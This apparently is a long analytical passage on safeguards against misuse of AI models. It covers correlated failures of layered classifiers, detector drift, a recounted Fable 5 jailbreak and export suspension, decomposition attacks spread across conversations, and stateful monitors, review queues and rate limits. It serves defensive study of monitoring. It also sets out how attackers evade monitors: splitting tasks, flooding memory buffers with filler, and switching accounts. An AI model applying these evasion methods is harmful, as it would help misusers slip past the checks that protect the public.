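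The usual argument for such layers is that their miss rates multiply. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they should miss 1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which five safety techniques that each fail 1% of the time reduce the chance of total failure to one in ten billion. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula without that assumption. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, the share that both miss is

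p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the layers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same inputs. For two layers that each miss 10%, the formula reduces to 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.43 gives a joint miss rate of 4.9%, so the second layer stops about half of what the first lets through. If the misses were unrelated, it would stop nine tenths.

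Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database, using 560 actions that the checks ought to block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions alone. Both missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent (10.5% × 10.5%). When Yang paired a judge with a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% alone, the two together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

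So a crude layer of a different kind can help more than another good layer of the same kind. Yang's results also show that testing a layer by itself can be misleading. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

Some of the overlap between judges exists because some cases are hard for any judge. Yang estimates this share at 32% to 62%, depending on the method, so the rest can't confidently be attributed to similar training. Nobody in this study was trying to evade the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of a set of cases from an area they were not written for.

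Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023. They ran adaptive automated attacks against each safeguard separately and against all seven together. Wherever the data were good enough to tell, the combined safeguards let through more attacks than expected from the separate tests. They also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with the 60% expected from the separate tests. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, cut the success rate of one type of attack from 74% to 3%. A second type of attack, with a thirtieth of the search effort, got past that safeguard 19% of the time.

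The safeguards' failures overlapped a great deal, but failures in two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model overlapped about as much. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so the experiment cannot show that similar designs caused the overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a safeguard whose failures overlap with the others' still helps if it blocks something they let through.

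Their result for probes is more worrying for Anthropic's design. One probe distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones well in ordinary testing but blocked none of the attack prompts. But the attacker in this experiment could check every candidate prompt against the probe before using it, whereas a customer of a hosted service would have to send each one as a request. Anthropic also trained its probe on far more of the model's activations.

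Cunningham and colleagues have some direct evidence that mixing types of classifier helps. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-team tests, the scores from their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than the scores from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. But these were old attacks, and the researchers chose the best mixture of scores on the same data they used to judge it, so the human tests of the finished system are better evidence.

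Greenblatt's formula assumes that requests are independent, just as the usual argument for layers assumes that layers are. A provider that multiplies probabilities across layers and then across requests can wrongly assume independence twice and get a number that means very little.

### Keeping a detector up to date

An unchanged classifier can also become less effective as attackers move on to new methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* measured this with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. As with the averages in Greenblatt's formula, a figure as low as 5.5% can hide a new method that the detector almost never catches.

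The researchers' remedy is to retrain the detector every week on new prompts that it has labelled itself, with no human labelling after the first month. This cut the share of missed jailbreaks to 0.3%, compared with 4% for a detector that wasn't retrained, at a false positive rate of 0.1% of prompts. It worked as well as having people label every prompt. New jailbreaks mostly resembled older ones, so the detector could usually recognise the next variant and learn from it.

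The method fails if a new attack looks nothing like the old ones, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that label. The researchers built the second monitor described earlier to catch such attacks by their effect. When an exchange produces a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the question and tries it on ten other forbidden questions. If it works on several kinds of question, it is probably a universal jailbreak. This monitor makes more mistakes on familiar attacks than the retrained detector, but it caught some new types that the detector missed. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible threats for human analysts, who could then add them to the training set.

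The dataset probably makes updating the classifier look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts come from only 76 methods, which the researchers sampled according to their popularity on a public website. They assumed that attackers do not know about the classifier or do not try to evade it. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private and tests it against the current classifier would not appear in such data.

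### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only the safeguards on Fable 5 keep its users from using the same abilities.

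Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an unusually wide safety margin as one of the safeguards. The company set the classifiers to block even requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and the dangerous ones begin at 70. If the service blocks everything above 40, a disguise that lowers the score by 20 points will get a request at 55 through, which is not much use to an attacker, but a request at 80 will still be blocked. A disguise that lowers the score by 50 points would get both through. The margin also blocks honest users' requests that score between 40 and 70.

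The margin matters particularly in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits, even though security professionals do this every day. It aims to allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group, "low-risk dual use", falls in between and includes finding flaws that other models can already find. The company expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as part of the margin. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the service sends it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

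At launch, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. It also warned that nobody could make them perfect.

### One bypass and an export order

Three days later, Fable 5 was no longer available. Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon told senior officials about this on Thursday 11 June, according to a Politico report relayed in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

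Accounts of the next day differ. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to take it down and had heard nothing beforehand about a threat to national security. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

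The order gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, so the official reasons come mainly from press reports. Officials believed the bypass released information about cyberattacks that the safeguards were supposed to withhold. Semafor reported that they also suspected a China-linked group had already used the same method, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this, saying that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations with the company and that it blocks its products in China.

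Anthropic replied that it aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, so that only narrow ones were easy, and to catch successful attacks quickly through monitoring. It said its standard had never been to stop every jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that a single narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that no leading developer could release a new model if governments recalled every model with such a bypass. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a legal process with clear technical grounds.

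The company's best evidence came later, when it gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers close to zero uplift, because they could already get the same help elsewhere.

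This answers the claim that Amazon's examples were themselves dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the method, because a bypass tried only on easy tasks might also work on hard ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it had two weeks to examine the matter with Amazon and the government, while officials had about a day. Because the model was so capable and the user might have been foreign, a short suspension while officials found out what the method could do is easier to defend than a permanent ban would have been.

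Anthropic's layered standard also depends on monitoring to find successful attacks and shut them down, but the episode offered little evidence that this works. The company learned of the bypass because Amazon reported it, and neither of Anthropic's posts describes its own monitors catching anyone who used it.

### A new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report, and it now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The fix is similar to the rapid response that Peng and colleagues tested. In both cases, a high success rate against a known technique doesn't guarantee success against the next one.

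Honest users were again inconvenienced, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they found both "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware also reported that the centre reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted its order.

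The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and removed the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. In exchange for a more predictable process, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

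Anthropic has been narrowing the margin since then. In its own tests, an update described in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. *Made with Fable 5.1*, on the model's successor, reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that drop comes from a change of policy rather than a better classifier, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though still not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic made this change less than three months after the government suspended Fable 5, which outsiders had tricked into finding vulnerabilities.

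Anthropic has also relaxed a data retention rule that its monitoring depended on. For Fable 5, Anthropic required that customers' data be kept for 30 days, which it said it needed to study and stop jailbreaks. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention until a new system is ready that stores the records on infrastructure the customer controls. For those customers, the classifiers have to catch an attack as it happens, because Anthropic keeps no record to search afterwards.

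## Monitoring a user across many conversations

When a user opens a new conversation, Anthropic's exchange classifier no longer has access to the old one. Someone with a long project can therefore spread it over many conversations and may never have to ask for anything that looks harmful.

In January 2025, a man used ChatGPT while planning an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel. According to press reports that Brown and colleagues cite, he asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but didn't directly ask how to build a bomb. A target shooter could ask any of the questions he did ask for innocent reasons.

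Researchers call splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless decomposition. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* defines it as a series of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, although no single request does. A monitor that sees only the latest request has almost no evidence of the goal, but one that has also seen all the earlier requests might have good evidence.

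Decomposition increases n, the number of requests in Greenblatt's formula, and reduces d, the chance that each request leads to action against the user. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, an attacker could send up to 12 requests for each hard question, so a project of 100 hard questions could become 1,200 requests. A detection rate of 0.42% over 1,200 requests protects about as well as 5% over 100. At 12 requests per question, decomposition therefore helps an attacker avoid detection only if it cuts the detection rate per request by more than a factor of 12.

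If the monitors flag the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, and the attacker's 1,200 requests look just like ordinary traffic, the monitors have a 70% chance of flagging at least one. But the expert who reviews a flagged request would need to see the other 1,199 to recognize the attack. Seeing only an ordinary question, the expert would clear the user, so d would be close to zero.

Stateful monitoring gives the reviewer, or another model, some of the user's history. It combines evidence from the user's separate requests and conversations, and flags the user when the combined evidence indicates a harmful project.

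### What an attacker gains by splitting a task

An attacker can already run weaker models that refuse nothing. Brown and colleagues therefore measured how much a strong, guarded model adds to what a weak one can do. They call the difference misuse uplift:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share of those tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. In a decomposition attack, the weak model splits the task, the strong model answers the parts, and the weak model combines the answers.

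To measure uplift, the researchers needed questions that the weak model couldn't answer and the strong model would refuse. Existing tests were unsuitable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a standard multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, without refusing. So the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous, then filtered the results.

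| Filter | A question passes if | Biology questions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4.1 has written it | 4,800 |
| Answerable | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all choose the same answer | 4,042 |
| Harmful | Claude Sonnet refuses it | 1,227 |
| Hard | Two weaker open models get it wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The paper's appendix describes three rounds of writing that add up to 7,500 questions rather than 4,800, but on either count the researchers kept only about 1%. They treated an answer as correct if the three models agreed on it. One of those models had written the question, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

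When the researchers put the 50 questions directly to GPT-5, it got 1.3% right because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%. Decomposition raised it to 45.3%, and an improved version reached 50.6%. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the parts, compared with about 1% of the original questions.

The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates the uplift, because guessing would get about 25% of four-option questions right, and the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, did about that well. By the researchers' formula, GPT-5 added roughly 20 to 26 percentage points. GPT-5 added nothing when the attacker's helper was Qwen3-235B, a stronger open model that got 73% right alone. Uplift was also smaller on a set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them.

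Decomposition had the greatest advantage over jailbreaks against the models that refuse most reliably. It had no advantage against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the best jailbreak got 67.3% of answers right and the improved decomposition attack got 65.6%, so an attacker had little reason to split the task. When a model was willing to answer a question directly, splitting the question made the results worse. A provider that improves its refusals should therefore expect some attackers to switch to decomposition, which leaves fewer failed jailbreaks in the log for a monitor to find.

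These tests don't isolate the effect of opening a new conversation for each part. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested this by giving nine models two lists of parts, each in three ways: all in one prompt, one at a time in a single conversation, or each in a new conversation. One list led to a phishing kit, which tricks people into entering their passwords on a fake page, and the other to a simple incendiary weapon. The study ran each combination of model, task and method 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs, and had another model score the results against a checklist. A run counted as a success if it met at least half the items.

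On average, the attack succeeded 18.7% of the time in one prompt, 26% over several turns and 37.4% across separate conversations. Models also refused less often as the parts were spread further apart, which supports the researchers' explanation that a model can detect the purpose more easily when it processes all the parts together.

Results varied widely between the models behind these averages. Splitting the task did not meaningfully help against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol met none of the items on the weapon checklist with any method. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that the threshold of half the items is arbitrary. Their results show that separate conversations can help an attacker, but 20 runs per combination are too few to rank the models.

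### What a monitor can remember

The simplest stateful monitor would store everything a user has written and reread it all whenever a new message arrived. The amount of reading would grow quickly. After 1,000 messages of similar length, this monitor would have read about 500,000 messages, counting repeats, compared with 1,000 for a monitor that reads each message once. Models can also read only a limited amount of text at a time. A practical monitor therefore has to leave something out, and an attacker can try to make it leave out evidence of an attack.

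| Design | What the provider keeps | When it flags the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | The latest requests, perhaps 30 | A classifier finds a harmful pattern in them | Newer harmless requests push out older harmful ones |
| Buffer | The 30 most suspicious requests so far | A classifier finds a harmful pattern in them | Parts that look entirely ordinary may never enter it |
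| Compressed history | The 20 messages most similar to descriptions of dangerous capabilities | A model judges the selection harmful | Copies of one message can crowd out the others |
| Inventory | A checklist of the components the user has obtained | The user has enough components of a known attack | Experts must have listed the attack beforehand |

Brown and colleagues tested the first two. The rolling window worked well when half of the attacker's requests were harmful but failed when he mixed in enough harmless ones. The buffer is harder to flood because it keeps requests based on their suspicion scores rather than their age. Each time the user sends a request, the provider updates the buffer and a classifier reads its contents from most to least suspicious. If the classifier labels the user harmful, the service denies his later requests.

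The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on single jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The harmless prompts were parts of ordinary WMDP questions on similar subjects, so they were harder to tell from harmful ones than most customer traffic would be.

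Adding the buffer raised the trained classifier's score on split questions only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79. It raised the score of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was apparently better at detecting how the requests fitted together, so adding memory to a small, cheap classifier may not improve detection much.

The buffer's main advantage was that it still worked when attackers hid harmful requests among many harmless ones. With detectors set to catch 90% of harmful cases, between 13% and 19% of the buffer's flags were correct, whether one in ten of the attacker's requests was harmful or one in 4,000. Over the same range, the share of correct flags from checks on single requests fell from 15.6% to almost zero.

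Even so, more than four in five of the buffer's flags were wrong. (The paper calls this share the false positive rate, a term that usually means the share of harmless users who are flagged.) Attackers would probably make up a much smaller share of users on a real service than in the simulation, so an even larger share of the flags would be wrong. A provider could use the flags to decide whom to watch more closely, but it should not ban people based on them.

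Seeing more history doesn't necessarily make a monitor better. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a codebase. Monitors that simply saw more of the history missed the task, and only one that kept track of suspicion as it accumulated caught it.

### When the user changes accounts

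Each account has its own buffer of stored requests, so if an attacker sends 30 revealing requests from 30 accounts, each buffer contains only one of them. Unless the provider can link the accounts to one person, the monitor has to judge each of those requests on its own.

Brown and colleagues did not measure how much using several accounts would reduce detection. They argue that opening accounts takes an attacker time and money, particularly if each one needs a different payment method, and that switching between accounts may create an unusual pattern. They also cite a cyber espionage campaign in which Anthropic found and banned the accounts even though the operators had split their intrusions into requests that each looked plausible.

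That case shows that a provider can sometimes catch people who use decomposition. But Anthropic's report did not specify how the operators divided their work among accounts, so the case isn't evidence that a monitor for single accounts still works when users switch accounts.

### An inventory of components

A buffer works only if the harmful parts look at least slightly more suspicious than the user's other requests. Isak and Dressman doubt that this is always true, because a harmless-looking answer may become dangerous only when the user combines it with something obtained weeks later. A monitor that has discarded the answer by then cannot link the two.

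The Magnet detector reads only the assistant's side of each conversation, so it tracks what the user has obtained rather than what they say they want. A criminal can give an innocent reason for a request just as a student or a novelist can, and the monitor has no easy way to check it. The content of the model's answer is harder to disguise.

Experts first write a list of components and record which ones each type of attack requires. After each conversation, a language model marks every component with 1 if the answers provided it and 0 if they didn't. If v_j is the row of marks for conversation j, the user's inventory after n conversations is

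V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR v_n

The OR works separately on each component, so V contains a 1 wherever at least one conversation did.

Suppose an invoice fraud needs four components: a list of a company's customers, a copy of its invoice design, a payment reminder, and a web address that resembles the company's. The provider flags anyone who has three of the four.

| Conversation | What the model provided | Marks | Inventory afterwards |
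|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A list of the customers | 1000 | 1000 |
| Tuesday | A soup recipe | 0000 | 1000 |
| Wednesday | A copy of the invoice design | 0100 | 1100 |
| Thursday | The same design again | 0100 | 1100 |
| Friday | A polite payment reminder | 0010 | 1110 |

The provider flags the user on Friday. The soup recipe and the repeated invoice design do not affect the flag, so he cannot hide the earlier components by sending filler or duplicates. The reviewer also gets a clear reason for the flag and can check it against the five conversations.

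The person reviewing the account may find that the user is the company's own bookkeeper. An inventory that never drops entries becomes less reliable as honest users' accounts age. Suppose each harmless conversation has a 1% chance of adding each of the four components, independently of the others. After 20 conversations, about 2% of honest users would have at least three components in their inventory. After 200, about 91% would. The provider could let old entries expire, but then a patient attacker could wait for that to happen.

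### How well the inventory worked

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, using the same language model for all three. One of the two assessed each conversation separately, and the other used a compressed history modelled on Azarafrooz's *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026).

| Detector | Share of attacks caught (recall) | Share of flags that were correct (precision) |
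|---|---|---|
| Each conversation alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

Either kind of memory made a large difference, and the choice between them mattered much less. The researchers describe the test set as balanced, which implies 168 attacks, and the percentages match that number. Magnet caught 126 of them and the compressed history caught 121, a difference of five that could easily be chance.

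A second test used copies of one conversation to try to fill up the compressed history. With 25 copies, the compressed history's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But with 15 copies, the compressed history did better than Magnet, with recall of 71% compared with 62%. Magnet's recall should have stayed the same, because copies cannot change an inventory. Its variation probably comes from the language model that fills in the marks. That 11-point variation is several times larger than the three-point gap in the main comparison.

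In another test, adding harmless conversations had little effect on any of the detectors. This is encouraging, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that such filler weakens a compressed history in particular.

The 75% is the detection rate for a whole project, so a provider cannot use it as d in Greenblatt's formula, which compounds d over 100 requests. If 200 groups faced a detector that caught 75% of projects, about 50 would escape, compared with 1.2 in Greenblatt's example. Isak and Dressman tested only projects with three or five parts. A monitor might catch more of any longer projects, because each would add more components to the inventory.

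How often Magnet flags honest users is easier to estimate. The published percentages imply that it wrongly flagged six of the 168 scenarios without a successful attack, or 3.6%. Some of those scenarios were failed attacks, which a provider might want to review, so the rate for honest users could be lower. If it were 3.6%, a service with a million honest users would flag 36,000 of them.

Isak and Dressman acknowledge that they studied only two types of harm and assumed that the attacker uses one user ID and does not adapt to the detector. A real attacker could open several accounts or send each component to a different company. In the second case, no company would have more than one or two components in its inventory, however well it linked its own accounts.

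Magnet also detects only attacks that experts have listed in advance and divided into parts that match what the attacker will ask for. In biology, the list might help someone plan a weapon, so the provider would have to keep it secret. Brown and colleagues' buffer needs no such list and might catch an attack nobody had foreseen, as long as some parts of it looked suspicious. A provider could run both, since the two designs have different weaknesses.

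### Flagging at the right time

The Oxford benchmark tests whether a flag comes in time to prevent the harm, which a recall figure doesn't show. It uses 6,219 traces, each a record of one conversation between a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools. Nearly half concern prompt injection, in which a web page or email that the agent reads contains hidden instructions. The user is often the victim in those cases, so the decomposition traces are more relevant to catching people who misuse a service.

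For each harmful trace, the researchers marked a harm window. It opens at the message in which the agent first commits to a harmful action, E, and closes with the action that completes the user's goal, O_exec:

W = [E, O_exec]

In one trace of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the agent drafts a deceptive email to a company's employees at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. At message 68, after using passwords from the replies, it makes the tool call that sends the company's financial data to the attacker. The harm window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68, and a monitor gets credit if its first flag falls in that window. A first flag at message 14 is too early, and one at message 71 is too late. Most windows are much shorter, with a median of 10 messages in the decomposition traces.

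Recall then has three parts:

recall = share flagged early + share flagged in the window + share flagged late

One monitor, built on Google's open model Gemma 4, read the whole conversation after every message and judged the user's requests taken together. On the main set of decomposition traces it had 97.5% recall, but its first flag fell within the window at most 15.4% of the time. (The researchers chose the best threshold for each measure separately, so the two figures may come from different settings.)

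Nearly all the flags outside the window came early. The monitor checked user messages as well as the agent's, and it often flagged the request immediately before the agent's first harmful commitment, which was one message too early to count. A monitor that read the same conversation but judged only the agent's latest action had slightly lower recall, at 95.3%, and its first flag fell in the window up to 45.7% of the time.

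A low score on this measure matters less to a provider that wants to catch attackers than to one that wants an agent to work without needless interruptions. If a user is about to make an agent do something harmful, flagging the request one message early is an advantage. Other early flags are more troublesome. The researchers examined 21 early flags, and many were for preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. In one case, the conversation had contained nothing harmful until then. A reviewer would have no grounds for a ban, so the flag would help only if the provider kept watching the user.

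For the benchmark, the researchers also made 1,644 copies of harmful traces, changed to end with the agent refusing to continue. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions flagged 28% to 48% of the copies on most of the models tested. The benchmark counts these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. But a provider may have good reason to review a user whose harmful request the model refused, since the user may rephrase it and try again.

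Late flags were rare, which is encouraging for a plan that depends on acting in time. But these monitors scored each message in order, as if the provider could stop the agent immediately. A provider that reviews its logs the next morning would act too late, even if its monitor recognised every attack.

The traces are also tidier than real traffic. Gemma 4 wrote all the agent's messages in the decomposition traces and invented the tools' results, and another language model marked where the harm began. When a model from a different company marked 40 of the traces, it chose exactly the same message in 27. The researchers also made a harder set by inserting harmless requests into about half of the gaps between harmful ones. This lowered the recall of the monitors built on Gemma 4 by no more than five percentage points, but the dilution was very mild compared with the one harmful request in 4,000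 that Brown and colleagues tried. Each trace is a single conversation, so the benchmark tests whether a monitor notices harm building up within a conversation but doesn't test whether it can connect one conversation to another.

### The false positive budget

In all the Oxford results, the monitor could flag up to 10% of harmless traces. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would flag 100,000 of them. If the false flags fell at random, a customer with 20 harmless conversations would have an 88% chance of at least one flag.

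Greenblatt's example allowed 0.1% of requests. For a conversation with seven requests, typical of the benchmark's harmful traces, that is about 0.7%, so the Oxford limit is about 14 times looser. The monitors depend on this looser limit. At 2%, five of the six main results for Gemma 4 have no usable threshold.

The monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10, and the researchers average five ratings for each message. If more than 2% of harmless conversations get the highest score, even the strictest threshold flags too many. The provider would need a monitor that distinguishes better among the most suspicious conversations, or a second check on everything the first one flags. A provider cannot infer from the 97.5% recall how many attackers it would catch until researchers repeat the test under a limit that is practical for a busy service.

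## Human review, bans, identity checks and rate limits

For a monitor's flag to stop misuse, someone has to decide whether the flagged user is misusing the service. If so, the provider has to block the user and keep them from coming back.

A flagged exchange joins a queue for human review. A reviewer reads it along with any of the user's other conversations that the provider has kept, then clears the user or escalates the case. The provider may pause the account while investigators look further. If they find misuse, the provider bans the account, searches for other accounts that share its payment card, device or network address, and may pass the evidence to other companies or the police.

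### The review queue

In Redwood Research's example, a million requests lead to 1,000 reviews. If 100 of the million requests are harmful, reviewers find misuse in about five of those reviews. If each review takes ten minutes and an expert's time costs $100 an hour, the 1,000 reviews take 167 hours, or 21 working days, and cost about $16,700. That is less than two cents per request served, which the operator of an expensive biology endpoint could easily afford.

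Reviewers may find it harder to stay alert when 199 out of 200 cases are innocent. If they wrongly clear half of the harmful exchanges that reach them, Greenblatt's detection rate, d, falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of catching someone within 100 requests falls from 99.4% to 92%.

Companies that moderate online platforms have the same problem. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that work, describes human reviewers as often overwhelmed by the number of cases and by complicated policies. Language models can help by summarising long evidence and drafting explanations of decisions. But the survey cites a study in which models that explained abusive posts tended to clean up the wording and leave out the harmful parts. A reviewer who reads only a model's summary of a suspicious conversation could therefore miss the evidence.

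The order in which reviewers look at cases also matters. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 100 that Anthropic developed to identify which cyber attackers deserve the most attention. The score adds the person's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Someone who accidentally gets a model to write self-spreading attack code has no harmful intent, so multiplying would put them at the bottom of the queue. Adding keeps them high enough for someone to review the case. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

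Even a correctly ordered review queue contains mostly harmless users. A harmless user who sends 1,000 requests will probably be flagged at least once, so one flag can't justify a ban. Three flags within 100 requests are much better evidence. If false flags fall at random, fewer than one in 6,000 harmless users would get at least three flags in 100 requests, compared with 88% of attackers if each of their requests had a 5% chance of being flagged.

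False flags are concentrated among certain users, though. A virologist whose ordinary work triggers the monitors 2% of the time has a 32% chance of getting at least three flags in 100 requests. Counting flags is a good way to decide which cases to review first, but a person still has to review them.

### Grounds for a ban

A human reviewer who reads a case may still be unable to tell whether the user intends harm. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes two researchers who used Claude to study toxins, apparently for therapeutic purposes, although the same methods could produce harmful compounds. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this work through, as designed. The company did not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, and it withheld their names.

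Anthropic banned the two researchers anyway, for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service. A provider can often prove that someone broke an access rule even when it cannot prove what they meant to do with the answers. But access rules give it no grounds to ban an attacker who lives in a supported country and opens an account under their own name.

Account rules can also catch misuse that a content monitor has little chance of recognising. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, and the personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play and didn't show that the apps charged users who thought they were talking to real people. Most of the studio's accounts belonged to known proxy networks, which pass on requests to hide where they come from. Anthropic says its general enforcement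 against abusive accounts often disrupts such networks.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the provider takes one day to review a flag and act on it. An attacker who sends all 100 of his requests in an afternoon finishes before anyone can ban him, however many the monitors flag. A limit of 20 requests a day stretches the project over five days. Flags on the last 20 requests still come too late, but a flag on any of the first 80 lets the provider act before he finishes. If each request independently has a 5% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in those 80 is 1 − 0.95^80, or 98.3%.

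If the limit is r requests a day and the delay is D days, the chance of catching a project of n requests in time is

P(caught in time) = 1 − (1 − d)^(n − rD)

When rD is at least n, the chance is zero. The table applies the formula to a project of 100 requests with d at 5%.

| Daily limit | Length of the project | Caught in time, one-day delay | Caught in time, three-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
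| None | One afternoon | 0% | 0% |
| 50 requests | 2 days | 92% | 0% |
| 20 requests | 5 days | 98% | 87% |
| 10 requests | 10 days | 99% | 97% |

Attackers still get some answers before they are banned. Half of them will have been flagged by their 14th request, but if the ban comes a day after the flag, an attacker who sends 20 requests a day can collect about 20 more answers in the meantime. Those answers would be of little help to a project that needs hundreds, but they could be enough for one that needs 30.

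Limits this low are also impractical for much of what providers sell. At 20 requests a day, a biologist with 1,000 harmless questions would need 50 days, and a coding agent can reach that limit in minutes. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, whose agents kept up several operations per second. At two requests per second, 100 requests take 50 seconds.

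A provider could instead pause an account automatically when three of its requests are waiting for review. On the figures above, and with no daily limit, this would stop 88% of attackers before their hundredth answer if the monitors and the pause work almost instantly. A wrongly paused customer waits a day for a reviewer, which is annoying but much better than losing the account.

Intrusions into computer networks leave even less time. The criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group, whom Anthropic caught using Claude, went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, they began stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. A provider that reviews its flags the next morning is too late to prevent the theft, though it can still help these victims clean up.

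A provider sometimes has reason to delay banning the first account it finds, because a ban alerts the operators, who may change their methods before investigators find their other accounts. But the operators can keep doing harm through any account left open. After detecting GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and warning victims where appropriate. In its report, Anthropic doesn't state how much the group achieved in that time.

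### When banned users return

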